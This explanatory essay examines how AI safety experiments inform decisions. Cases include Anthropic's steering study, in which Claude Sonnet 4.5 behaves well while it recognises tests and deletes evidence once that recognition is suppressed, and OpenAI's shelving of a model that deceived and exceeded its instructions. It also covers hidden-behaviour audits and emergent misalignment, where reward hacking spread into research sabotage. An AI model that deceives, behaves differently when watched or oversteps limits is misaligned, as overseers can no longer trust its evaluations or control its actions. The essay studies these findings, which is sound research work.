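Google DeepMind's main example comes from Anthropic, which released the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a report on the company's tests of the model, describes 100 invented scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior. In one, the model plays a company's assistant and reads emails showing that a compliance scan is about to expose the assistant's misconduct. During a maintenance window, it could delete the evidence without leaving a record.

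The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, took a misaligned action in about 11 percent of these scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took none. But in more than 80 percent of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it might be in a test. Anthropic therefore had two explanations for the drop: the model had become better behaved, or it was behaving well because it recognized the tests. If the second was right, the tests were much weaker evidence of how the model would behave with customers.

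To find out, the researchers interfered with the model's internal recognition that it was being tested. A model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers took the activations for a sentence about an AI undergoing testing and subtracted those for a sentence about an AI having an ordinary conversation. The difference is a direction that roughly represents "this is a test". While the model worked through the scenarios, they pushed its activations the opposite way. They tried several directions of this kind, and others from sparse autoencoders, which split activations into more readable parts.

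They repeated the experiment on two other tests:

| Test | Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes that it suspects a test | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, with recognition suppressed | Misaligned actions by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
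| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Any strong push might make a model misbehave, so as a baseline the researchers pushed just as hard in ten random directions. The model took no misaligned actions, which makes it much more likely that its recognition of tests mattered.

Google DeepMind summarizes the result as a misalignment rate of roughly 8 percent that the tests had hidden, which is more definite than the experiment supports. The 8–9 percent came from the most effective direction, and most of the others gave between 1 and 5 percent or nothing. The researchers also adjusted the strength of the push by hand to get the largest visible effects without making the model incoherent, and a push may damage a model's judgment as well as its ability to recognize tests, so 8 percent may be too high. It could also be too low, because the method may have suppressed only part of the recognition.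 The figure shows that some of the good behavior depended on recognizing the test, but it doesn't measure how the model behaves when nobody is testing it.

Anthropic also pointed out that the rate stayed below Claude Sonnet 4's. In the tempting scenarios, the gap is only two or three prompts in a hundred, which could be due to chance. The sabotage test is better evidence of a real improvement.

### What Anthropic did with the result

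The experiment was part of the assessment before launch, so it bore most directly on whether to release the model. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, and wrote that the model's ability to recognize tests left some doubt about several results but that it was still confident the model was much more honest and harmless than earlier ones. The formal release process in the system card instead used tests of dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, to decide which safeguards the model needed.

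Anthropic also had to decide how to test models. It called the model's evaluation awareness an urgent sign that its test scenarios had to become more realistic, and recommended that developers routinely examine models' internals before release. During the assessment, it had already added a filter that used another model to reject messages that looked unrealistic. The filter reduced evaluation awareness by about 25 percent and raised misaligned behavior by about 5 percent.

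For a later model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic declined to publish full results from tests about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. In a passage that the programmer and blogger Willison quotes, the company explained that the model often recognized these tests, and that it no longer trusted them to represent real situations. Another Anthropic system card includes a repeat of the suppression experiment. So the company changed what it tested and what it reported. The experiment may have contributed to these changes, but staff could also see the model's suspicions in its answers, without examining its internals.

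Nobody outside Anthropic can know what it would have done after a different result. A worse result was possible, because an earlier version of the model exceeded Claude Sonnet 4's rate in some cases when the researchers suppressed its recognition. If the final version had reached 40 percent, the company might have trained it further or released it with a stronger warning. If nobody had run the experiment, the company might have released the same model on the same day with more doubt about its tests. If it would have released the model after every plausible result, the experiment could not have changed that choice and was useful only for later decisions about testing.

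The project also began without a plan like the one in Google DeepMind's table. By Google DeepMind's account, it started when Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they pushed the model toward thinking it was in real use. The model blackmailed people more often. The theory of change and the North Star describe the project well in hindsight, but they are more useful for planning the next project than as evidence that this one needed them.

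### Newer models and the same question

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also found that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in an evaluation in 16.6 percent of AISI's test scenarios, compared with 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo Research, a nonprofit, measured very little deception but could not rule out that evaluation awareness was part of the reason (Fortune, 2025).

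Counting the answers that mention a test becomes less useful when nearly all answers do. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 tempting scenarios and wanted to compare the answers that mentioned a test with those that didn't. The final version of the model gave too few answers that didn't mention one, so the researchers had to use an earlier version.

Models that are more aware of being tested don't necessarily change their behavior more. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, was much more aware of being tested than earlier models, but that this had only modest effects on its behavior. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect again for each model. A developer that plans to use a low misalignment rate as evidence for release should decide before testing how large an effect would disqualify that evidence.

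### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Test results stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported on September 28 that the company had confirmed the decision. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

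OpenAI had set a launch month for GPT-6.1 Astra, so its default option, releasing the model, is on record. Cancelling also meant giving up a model that, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, people expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help. Those are the tasks on which a model that exceeds its instructions is most dangerous. The cancellation is therefore one of the clearest public cases of an alignment result changing a developer's choice, though only OpenAI knows whether other considerations, such as having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, made the decision easier. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

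The word "bar" implies that OpenAI had a standard before it saw the results, and outsiders can see parts of it. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) list the alignment tests for the previous model. They cover whether it obeys restrictions and warnings, whether it deceives users about code or a broken search tool, and how it behaves in realistic work environments. Other tests check for models that only pretend to be aligned. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes alignment tests and close monitoring as part of using a model internally, before customers get it.

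OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives a written threshold for dangerous abilities. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the "Critical" level, which requires stronger safeguards, if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Jain's public explanation for GPT-6.1 Astra gives no comparable threshold for deception. It names the kinds of behavior that counted against the model, but not how much would have been acceptable. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model failed to meet a preset numerical limit or managers judged the results too bad after seeing them.

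If the threshold is known, a researcher who wants to influence such a decision could work out how accurate a test must be and whether a better test might change the outcome. Otherwise, they have to ask the people who decide, as the researcher in the training-stage example did.

### How designs fail

A weak baseline is hard to notice because the result is still true. If a report compared the training stage only with the unchanged model, its finding that the stage removes 50 percent of deceptive answers would be accurate but would lead to the wrong choice. Google DeepMind warns that methods that use a model's internals to influence its training always compete with getting better training data. To find such alternatives, a researcher can ask what the decision-maker would try if the new method didn't exist.

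People tend to move a threshold when the result is close to it. Suppose the stage removes 52 percent of deceptive answers, and the engineer who built it argues that 50 percent should be enough because deception about contracts is more harmful than anyone had assumed. The engineer may be right, but the head can ask whether anyone would have argued for changing the threshold if the result had been 68 percent. Recording the reasons for the threshold when setting it makes it easier to distinguish a good reason to change it, such as new information about the consequences of a delay, from disappointment with the result.

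A rigid threshold can let a model pass on a misleading test result. If Anthropic had promised to release any model with a misalignment rate below 5 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have passed with a score of 0 percent, which it got partly because it recognized the tests. Anthropic treats even its thresholds for dangerous abilities as reference points. Its chief executive and another senior officer consider all the evidence and decide whether a model has crossed one. This protects the company from a misleading test, but it also makes it hard for anyone else to see whether a test result affected the decision. A company could instead fix the threshold and allow exceptions only with a written reason.

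A proxy can also stop tracking the goal. Holmes and colleagues describe measurements that look rigorous but drift from what they are supposed to represent, and Anthropic's tempting scenarios drifted in this way as its models learned to recognize them. The number of times a model mentions a test is also only a proxy for recognition. In the compliance-scan scenario, Anthropic's model did not mention a test when it refused to delete the files, but it deleted them once the researchers suppressed its recognition. If a developer trained a model never to mention tests, the count would fall to zero, but the model might still recognize tests as well as it did before.

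Optimizing for a proxy can make it less reliable. Suppose researchers want to know how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and they need a steering direction that suppresses its recognition of tests. Google DeepMind recommends choosing the direction by how well it suppresses that recognition, and not using the misalignment rate until the end. Choosing the direction that produces the most misbehavior would select for directions that cause misbehavior in other ways. The team also recommends regularly asking how a method could succeed on the proxy but fail at the goal, and trying the method on different data.

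Finally, a good result can arrive too late to affect the choice. AISI received its version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 22, 2025, and Anthropic published the system card before the end of the month. That left AISI at most eight days to find a problem, and Anthropic even less time to confirm and fix it. AISI sensibly presented its findings as preliminary.

A researcher with a fixed deadline can trade accuracy for speed. In the training-stage example, if the researcher scored 500 summaries from each version, a stage that removes only 40 percent of deception would pass about one time in twenty, more often than with 2,000. But if the smaller study is ready on June 20 and the larger one on July 3, only the smaller one can affect this launch.

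## Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind: a test that redirected a team

Google DeepMind's advice to tie research to a proxy task came partly from its own disappointment with sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a model's activations into parts that people can understand. Its interpretability team spent much of 2024 on the method. In March 2025, after comparing it with a much simpler one, the team made this research a lower priority. It published both the experiment and the decision, so outsiders can examine how one led to the other.

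### Two ways to read a model's activations

A model's activations are a list of numbers, and any single number usually means little because it responds to many unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model stores more concepts than the list has numbers, giving each concept a direction, which is a pattern across the whole list. Any piece of text involves only a few concepts, so its activations would be a sum of a few directions.

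A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, explain, it first turns the activations x into a strength z for each of a large set of features, with most strengths at zero. It then rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions d, each multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

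Here b is a constant and x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. Training looks for the features that make the following sum as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty, weighted by λ, for using many features at once. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 features for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model whose activations have 2,304 numbers. Nobody chooses the features in advance. After training, a person or another model reads the texts in which a feature is strongest and labels it, for example as "legal terms".

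A linear probe, by contrast, starts from a concept that somebody has already chosen. To detect harmful requests, a researcher collects prompts labeled harmful or harmless, records the model's activations on each as a list of numbers, and fits one weight for each number in the list. The weighted sum is the prompt's score, and a high score means the prompt is probably harmful. Researchers call such a probe dense because it uses the whole list. It takes little compute to train, but it needs labeled examples and detects only the one concept.

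### Better scores in early 2024

In April 2024, Google DeepMind listed the team's two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them. The team judged its progress by how closely an autoencoder reconstructed the model's activations and how few features it used. Using fewer features usually increases the reconstruction error, so a new design counted as an improvement if it had a lower error with the same number of features. The team found some designs that met this standard.

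Google DeepMind later wrote that in the first six months it had learned little about whether the method could make any activation readable, which was what it wanted to know. Researchers had shown that nothing broke when they scaled the method up to very large models. But perfect reconstruction was unrealistic, and nobody knew how low the error had to be or what lowering it would make possible. Nanda, the team's leader, called the scores "pretty mediocre metrics" in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Other groups had the same problem. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues wrote in *SAEBench* that most earlier work on sparse autoencoders relied on measures of unclear practical relevance.

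If the team had listed the scores it could plausibly reach and what it would do after each, it would not have listed stopping for any of them. After a lower error it would have tried to lower the error further, and after a higher one it would have tried another design.

### The reframed question

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who wrote the team's March 2025 account, asked instead whether sparse autoencoders could beat simple methods at something useful today. They reasoned that if a method would one day help with ambitious goals, such as detecting a model that only pretends to be aligned, it should already make something new possible. They looked for a task that other people cared about and that they could measure objectively and describe without mentioning interpretability. To give the method a fair chance, they also wanted a task where sparse autoencoders might have an advantage.

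They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in prompts, including kinds of prompts the detector had never seen. A dense probe can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. If the harmful examples are shorter, for instance, it may partly learn to detect short prompts. Smith and colleagues expected a sparse probe, limited to a few meaningful features, to be less prone to this mistake. They predicted that the dense probe would do at least as well on familiar kinds of prompts, but thought the sparse one might do better on unfamiliar kinds.

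In the extended template, the project would look roughly like this:

> We are studying probes built from sparse autoencoders to find out whether they detect harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts better than ordinary linear probes, so that our team can decide whether to keep working mainly on sparse autoencoders or move to other research. Without an answer we would continue, but we would move if the ordinary probes were clearly better.

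The wording is a reconstruction. The team would have counted it a success if the autoencoder won, or if a probe that worked in a different way came close. But the team's account gives no figure for how large a loss would make the team move on, and no date for the choice.

### The harmful-intent experiment

The researchers used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model would refuse. They combined harmful requests from one public collection with ordinary requests from another. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks (text designed to get a model to comply) to some harmful requests. They also turned some harmful-looking texts into innocent tasks, such as counting the words in them.

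This gave them 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 of the same kinds for validation. Another 3,850 prompts were out of distribution, meaning they differed systematically from the training data. They came from different collections and used jailbreaks and innocent tasks that the researchers had kept out of training.

The first results were disappointing, and the researchers suspected that their autoencoders were at a disadvantage because they had been trained on general text formatted as chat messages, not on the model's own conversations. The team therefore fine-tuned them on real chats and tried training new ones on chats from scratch. The two approaches worked about equally well.

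Each score in the table is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A detector that guesses would score 0.5, and a perfect one would score 1.

| Detector | Familiar kinds of prompts | Unfamiliar kinds of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Dense linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Best single feature | Much worse, even on the training prompts | Below the dense probe, though close in some cases after fine-tuning |
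| About 20 features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the dense probe |
| Dense probe on rebuilt activations | About 0.002 lower than on the originals | About 0.04 to 0.05 lower than on the originals |

Most of the improvement from adding features came with the first five, but according to the summary of the results, fitting the training prompts took about 20. These probes lost accuracy on unfamiliar prompts while the dense probe lost almost none, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Fine-tuning on chats closed only about half the gap.

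The last row helps to explain the loss. With the original autoencoder, replacing the activations with their reconstructions reduced the probe's performance about 27 times as much on unfamiliar prompts as on familiar ones. So the autoencoder had discarded information that hardly mattered except on unfamiliar prompts. An average reconstruction error would not have revealed this, because it doesn't show which information is missing.

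The experiment provided less evidence about whether better autoencoders would solve the problem. Smith and colleagues suggested that harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would not isolate it. Alternatively, their autoencoders may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them, and further research might fix that. They guessed that several of these causes contributed. The cause mattered to their choice because a fixable fault is a reason to continue. Fine-tuning helped, which suggests that at least part of the fault was fixable.

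The test was also lopsided, because the dense probe scored 0.999 and the autoencoder could at best have matched it. On a task where ordinary probes did poorly, the autoencoder could have outperformed them, and a failure to do so would have been more convincing.

### An error in the data

Sparse autoencoders did help the researchers find a flaw in their data, which they had not set out to test. Among the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, they found one that seemed to respond to question marks. Some of the harmless prompts were questions, but all the harmful ones were instructions. A probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks, so the team removed this and other formatting differences before running the final comparison.

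Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes, unless they had read through the data. They also pointed out that the cleaning made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoder. The dense probe learned from data that the autoencoder had helped to correct, and without that correction it would presumably have done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

But the autoencoder may not have been necessary. Other researchers found similar errors by running a linear probe over a large body of ordinary text and reading the highest-scoring passages. If the team had tried this on its own data, it would have known whether the autoencoder had a real advantage or was only convenient.

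### The decision and the parallel findings

The team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment" (SAE stands for sparse autoencoder). It planned to study how models change during training, models trained to deceive, and models that reason at length. It kept SAEs as a tool and still considered some research on their limits valuable, but it speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

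Smith and colleagues called their results disheartening "but not enough to pivot on their own". Other studies had found that sparse autoencoders did poorly at removing knowledge from models and at steering their behavior, and Apollo Research had found linear probes better at detecting deception. Anthropic, however, had reported a slight advantage for sparse autoencoders in detecting requests related to the misuse of biology.

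*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) was the broadest of the parallel studies, testing probes on 113 datasets with tasks that ranged from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers asked whether adding sparse autoencoders would help someone who already had five standard methods. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score and measured it on new data, once with only the standard methods available and once with the autoencoder probes added.

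With plenty of balanced data, an autoencoder probe won the selection on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding an option can make results worse because a method sometimes wins on validation data by luck. The researchers then tried conditions in which they thought readable features might help more:

| Condition | What they varied | Result with sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
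| Little data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain |
| Unbalanced data | From 5% to 95% of examples with the property | No meaningful average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels changed | No meaningful average gain over logistic regression |
| Changed inputs | Eight datasets with, for example, another language or altered names | Often worse than logistic regression |

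Logistic regression is a standard way to fit a linear probe. The autoencoder probes were the best choice on some datasets, but Kantamneni and colleagues found no way to benefit from this consistently. Their design answers the objection that the harmful-intent task was too easy for the baseline, because they used many tasks and made them harder on purpose.

Several findings can together change a choice even if each is too weak to change it alone. Suppose the team began 60 percent confident that sparse autoencoders deserved most of its effort and would move on if its confidence fell below 25 percent. Suppose each negative finding is also twice as likely if they don't deserve that effort as if they do. The first finding lowers the team's confidence to 43 percent, the second to 27 percent and the third to 16 percent. The team moves on only after the third finding, although that finding is no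 stronger than the others. Before dismissing a weak study as worthless, a researcher should therefore check whether other people are about to finish similar ones.

This arithmetic assumes the findings are independent, but they were not entirely. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both the harmful-intent experiment and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, and Arthur Conmy, another member of the experiment's team, had co-written the study on removing knowledge. The two probing studies also relied mainly on Google's autoencoders for the same model, although Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. If overlap made the second and third findings only 1.3 times as likely, the team would end at 31 percent confidence and carry on. The team published no such numbers, so outsiders can't tell how close the choice was.

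### An objection to the task

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that the experiment was a poor test of sparse autoencoders. In an exchange copied into the post's comments, Marks wrote that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce probes that work better on unfamiliar data. The experiment tested whether probes work better when they depend on only a few concepts. Marks saw no strong reason to expect this, and it could be false however good the autoencoder is. Marks still valued the result as evidence about interpretability in general, and complained of "bad judgement" in the field's choice of practical tasks.

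One reader added that the comparison favored the probe from the start. An autoencoder loses some information when it compresses activations, while a linear probe learns exactly the concept that the labels define. The model may represent harm slightly differently from the labels. An autoencoder that found the model's version would score worse than the probe, yet might be more useful for predicting what the model will do. The reader proposed testing whether features can predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse.

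Nanda, the team's leader, replied that the team had changed direction because of many results and that its members disagreed about how much weight this one deserved. Nanda argued that if practical use is the reason to work on sparse autoencoders, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. A narrow loss would have been acceptable, but the size of the gap suggested that the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts.

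The objection is valid against the claim that the experiment shows how well sparse autoencoders capture a model's concepts, because a task is a poor proxy for this if a good autoencoder would fail it nearly as often as a bad one. Smith and colleagues partly conceded the point when they wrote that they had become less sure whether even an ideal autoencoder should win.

It weakens the decision less. A developer that wants to catch harmful requests can use a linear probe, whatever the reason the autoencoder lost. Marks also accepted that when a method unrelated to interpretability wins, the field has one fewer reason to need interpretability. The remaining dispute was over which tasks the field should test next. Marks thought most of the value of interpretability lay in cases where nobody can collect data that separates a bad habit from a good one, such as distinguishing a model that reports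 what it believes from one that reports what it thinks people believe. A probe needs such data, so it can't simply outperform interpretability in those cases.

Marks had worked on an example in which a classifier learns to guess people's professions from biographies where profession and gender always go together. A researcher then uses a sparse autoencoder to remove the features related to gender. But deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, which Marks acknowledged made the example less impressive.

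### Random features that score almost as well

In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues examined the scores the team had relied on in early 2024. They first created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time, so they could check which features an autoencoder recovered. In the more realistic version, some features were much rarer than others. Although all four designs they tested explained about 71 percent of the variation in the activations, three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of features for each input, recovered 43 percent.

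The test supports the team's complaint that it had learned little from reconstruction scores, because designs with nearly the same score differed about fivefold in what they found. It is weaker evidence about autoencoders trained on real models, because the artificial features occurred independently of one another, while real concepts often occur together.

The researchers also trained autoencoders on real models while keeping part of each autoencoder near random values. If the usual scores measured meaningful learning, these autoencoders should have scored far worse than fully trained ones.

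| Measure | Fully trained | Directions kept near random values |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well labels predict when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Each "near random" direction could move up to about 37 degrees from its starting point, which is more freedom than the phrase suggests. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the reconstruction score fell to 0.58, so training the directions does improve reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how the field evaluates sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method.

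### Audits and training at Anthropic

In the exchange about the experiment, Nanda was most enthusiastic about tasks that involve debugging or understanding a model, partly because of an auditing game that Marks had worked on. In an audit, investigators try to discover what is wrong with a model without knowing what to look for, so they can't train a probe in advance. In Marks's game, researchers used sparse autoencoders to find a goal that colleagues had hidden in a model. But searching the training data by meaning also worked well, because some of the documents were obviously suspicious.

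Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, including Marks and Conmy, ran a larger test in *AuditBench* (2026). They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and to avoid admitting it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the behavior. With ordinary chat alone, it found the behavior in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best tool, which had a second model write varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

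This result counts against sparse autoencoders on the kind of task that was supposed to suit them, but it tested one particular tool. The agent received the strongest features from 50 general prompts and could not use the autoencoder to follow up its own suspicions. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often failed to use good evidence from a tool because they ignored it or couldn't pick it out from the noise. A skilled human might have done better, but a developer that wants automated audits today has to choose tools based on how well they work for agents.

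The clearest case of practical use is Anthropic's, described in April 2026, of using sparse autoencoders while training Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic picked out features for worrying concepts, including deception and cheating on tasks, and added others its researchers noticed along the way. It regularly sampled records of the model's training and flagged those in which a feature was stronger than in 99 percent of a comparison set. Another model grouped the flagged records and removed uninteresting ones, such as fiction about deception. People then read the most worrying groups.

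Anthropic wrote that it sometimes fixed training problems that this process had uncovered. So the features led a developer to change how it trained a model, which the reconstruction scores of 2024 had not done. But Anthropic didn't compare the features with a simpler method. It had named most of the concepts beforehand and built pairs of contrasting examples to find the matching features. Those pairs could also be used to train a linear probe, and Google DeepMind's results suggest that a probe might have worked as well or better.

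A sparse autoencoder may still be more convenient for this purpose, since one autoencoder covers a long list of concepts and researchers can add new ones without collecting more examples. The same report gives less reason to use autoencoders for influencing the model. Anthropic tested which internal directions changed how often the model took destructive actions. The candidates included autoencoder features, but the groups with reliable effects were directions for emotions and personality traits, which the company had mostly found by contrasting the model's activations on different texts.

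### How the decision looks now

The decision looks right for the team that made it. It was based on the finding that simple methods usually work better once researchers know which concept they want, and later work mostly agrees. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and recommends starting with a well-tuned probe for a known target. It finds sparse autoencoders more compelling for discovery, or when researchers can reuse one set of features for many questions. It cites a comparison of methods for making a model answer in a chosen language, in which a simple direction scored 84.5 and a sparse autoencoder 42.3, although the two used different layers of the model. One exception is a study mentioned by Google DeepMind in which sparse autoencoders were better than simple methods at detecting personal information,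 although they were worse when all the text was in English.

The choice was also easy to reverse, so it needed less evidence than a permanent one. The team kept its tools and said it might return to the method if somebody solved its main problems. In December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a new collection that includes sparse autoencoders. If the decision had been wrong, the team would have lost some months of progress on a method that other groups were still improving.

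The experiment's timing is easier to criticize. It needed a trained autoencoder, some labeled prompts and an ordinary probe, so the team could probably have run a rough version in early 2024. If the team had followed Steinhardt's rule of starting with the part most likely to fail, it would have run the experiment before the work on reconstruction scores.

The team also suggested that the whole field had invested too much in sparse autoencoders, which is harder to assess. The answer depends on how valuable discovery is and whether methods that need fewer resources discover the same things. AuditBench suggests that they often do, while Anthropic's monitoring shows that sparse autoencoders can find problems worth fixing. If every group had stopped working on them in March 2025, Anthropic might not have had a method ready to use on that scale a year later.

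Anthropic could help settle this by training linear probes on its existing pairs of examples and running them on the same training records. If the probes flagged the same problems, the company could avoid training an autoencoder for its next model. If they missed serious ones, Google DeepMind would have a reason to return to the research.

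## Findings that changed practice with no decision in view

The sparse autoencoder experiment changed a team's plans because the team had designed it to inform them, but other findings change what people do even though nobody was trying to inform a decision. One example is emergent misalignment, in which a small amount of training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a language model behave badly in many unrelated ways. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported it in February 2025, and Betley called it "a totally accidental finding" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025).

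### A score of 40 out of 100

The group was studying whether language models can report facts about themselves that nobody has told them. It first trained models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on examples of risky choices, such as taking a 50 percent chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50. The examples never used words like "risk", but afterwards GPT-4o described its decisions as "bold" and "risk-seeking".

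Next, the researchers trained models on 6,000 requests for code, each followed by an answer that contained a security flaw without mentioning it. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code. When the researchers asked it to rate the security of its code from 1 to 100, it answered 15. They then asked it to rate its own alignment, and it answered 40. Evans recalls thinking that the model might really be misaligned and that they should find out.

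The computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe, but it refused. Surprisingly, in response to harmless questions, it wrote that AIs should enslave humans and advised a user who was tired of their husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave clearly misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on a selection of such questions and 5.9 percent of the time on a larger set. Quanta Magazine reports that GPT-4o almost never gave such answers without the extra training.

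The group then changed the training data to find the cause, and Evans described the results in a 2026 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours. When the researchers replaced the flawed code with secure code, the misalignment disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when they kept the flawed code but had the user ask for it, for example for a computer security class. Flawed code alone was not enough to cause the misalignment. It seems to have mattered that the model gave the code to someone who had not asked for flaws and might not notice them.

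A researcher estimating the value of this experiment in advance would probably have put it near zero. The group ran a small survey asking people to predict the result, and the respondents did not expect it. Evans knows of no theory that predicted it either. The formula for the value of information can include only outcomes that somebody has thought of, and hardly anyone would have found this one plausible, so the question would not have seemed relevant to a decision.

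But looking also cost very little, because the model already existed. Suppose a discovery of this kind is worth $10 million, and an afternoon of asking the model odd questions has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing one. The afternoon is then worth $10,000 on average, far more than it costs.

### How the finding became a question about training

Other groups soon took up the result. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) reported that the effect was stronger in the newer GPT-4.1 and persisted in models that reason before answering. In June 2025, researchers at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports, and got malicious answers 40 percent of the time.

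That same month, OpenAI published an explanation. Its researchers suggested that a model learns many personalities from its original training text, and that training it on insecure code or wrong medical advice strengthens an immoral one. They found internal features associated with such personalities. Before behaving badly, a reasoning model also wrote that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona". Further training on good examples could reverse the effect.

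In November 2025, Anthropic asked whether the same thing could happen in training like its own. The original experiment was artificial, since no developer sets out to train a model on secretly flawed code. But developers do train models by reinforcement learning on scored coding tasks, and a model can sometimes get a high score by cheating, which is known as reward hacking. According to Evans in the 80,000 Hours interview, Anthropic added some tasks that allowed cheating to its standard training setup. As the model learned to cheat, it also became misaligned in ways unrelated to coding. When the researchers used it for safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work.

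Here the question concerned a choice that a developer has to make. In the extended template, the team that trains the next model would decide whether to tolerate some cheating, remove the tasks that allow it, or change the instructions the model sees during training. The default might be to tolerate it, because cheating on a few coding tasks looks like a minor nuisance. A finding that cheating spreads into sabotage is a strong reason to change that default.

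| When | Question | Who could act on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 to January 2025 | Can a model describe habits it has learned? | Truthful AI, choosing its next experiment |
| February 2025 | Does training on insecure code change other behavior? | Other researchers, choosing what to study |
| June 2025 | What happens inside the model, and can more training undo it? | A developer whose model has already gone wrong |
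| November 2025 | Does cheating in realistic training cause it, and what prevents it? | A developer deciding how to train its next model |

An answer that a developer could use to repair a model came about four months after the first paper, and a developer studied the problem in its own kind of training about nine months after the paper. Truthful AI did not have to name the later decision. Anthropic was much better placed to do so because it knew how it trained its models.

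One remedy in Anthropic's study was inoculation prompting. During training, developers add an instruction that the bad behavior is acceptable in this setting, for example that cheating on the task is fine. The model can then learn to cheat without learning that it is the sort of assistant that deceives people. Truthful AI's test with the computer security class relied on the same idea. The group ran that test to find a cause of the effect, but it also pointed toward a way to prevent it.

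Later work by Evans's group gives developers a reason for caution. The group tried three remedies: inoculation prompting, mixing the bad examples with many good ones, and training on good examples afterwards. With any of these, the model looked almost fully aligned on ordinary questions but still misbehaved when a question resembled the bad examples.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model mostly on normal recipes, but every recipe with fish or seafood contained something poisonous. The model then gave sensible advice on making money quickly, such as freelancing, but when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. A developer that compared remedies using only a standard set of questions could therefore choose one that hides the problem. Evans recommends testing models in a very wide range of situations, though a developer may still not think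 to ask about ships.

The finding has also raised doubts about models that developers use internally. To measure how dangerous a model could be, developers make versions that answer every request, including requests for help with attacks. In 2026, researchers found that some of Anthropic's versions had also become somewhat malicious, which Anthropic had not intended. This matters for any team deciding how far to trust such a model in its own work.

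Emergent misalignment has also been useful to projects with a plan. Google DeepMind describes one by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, who wanted to control what a model learns when nobody can remove a misleading cue from its training data. After several ideas failed, they found a method that removes unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training. Among other tests, they checked whether the method prevented emergent misalignment without any change to the data.

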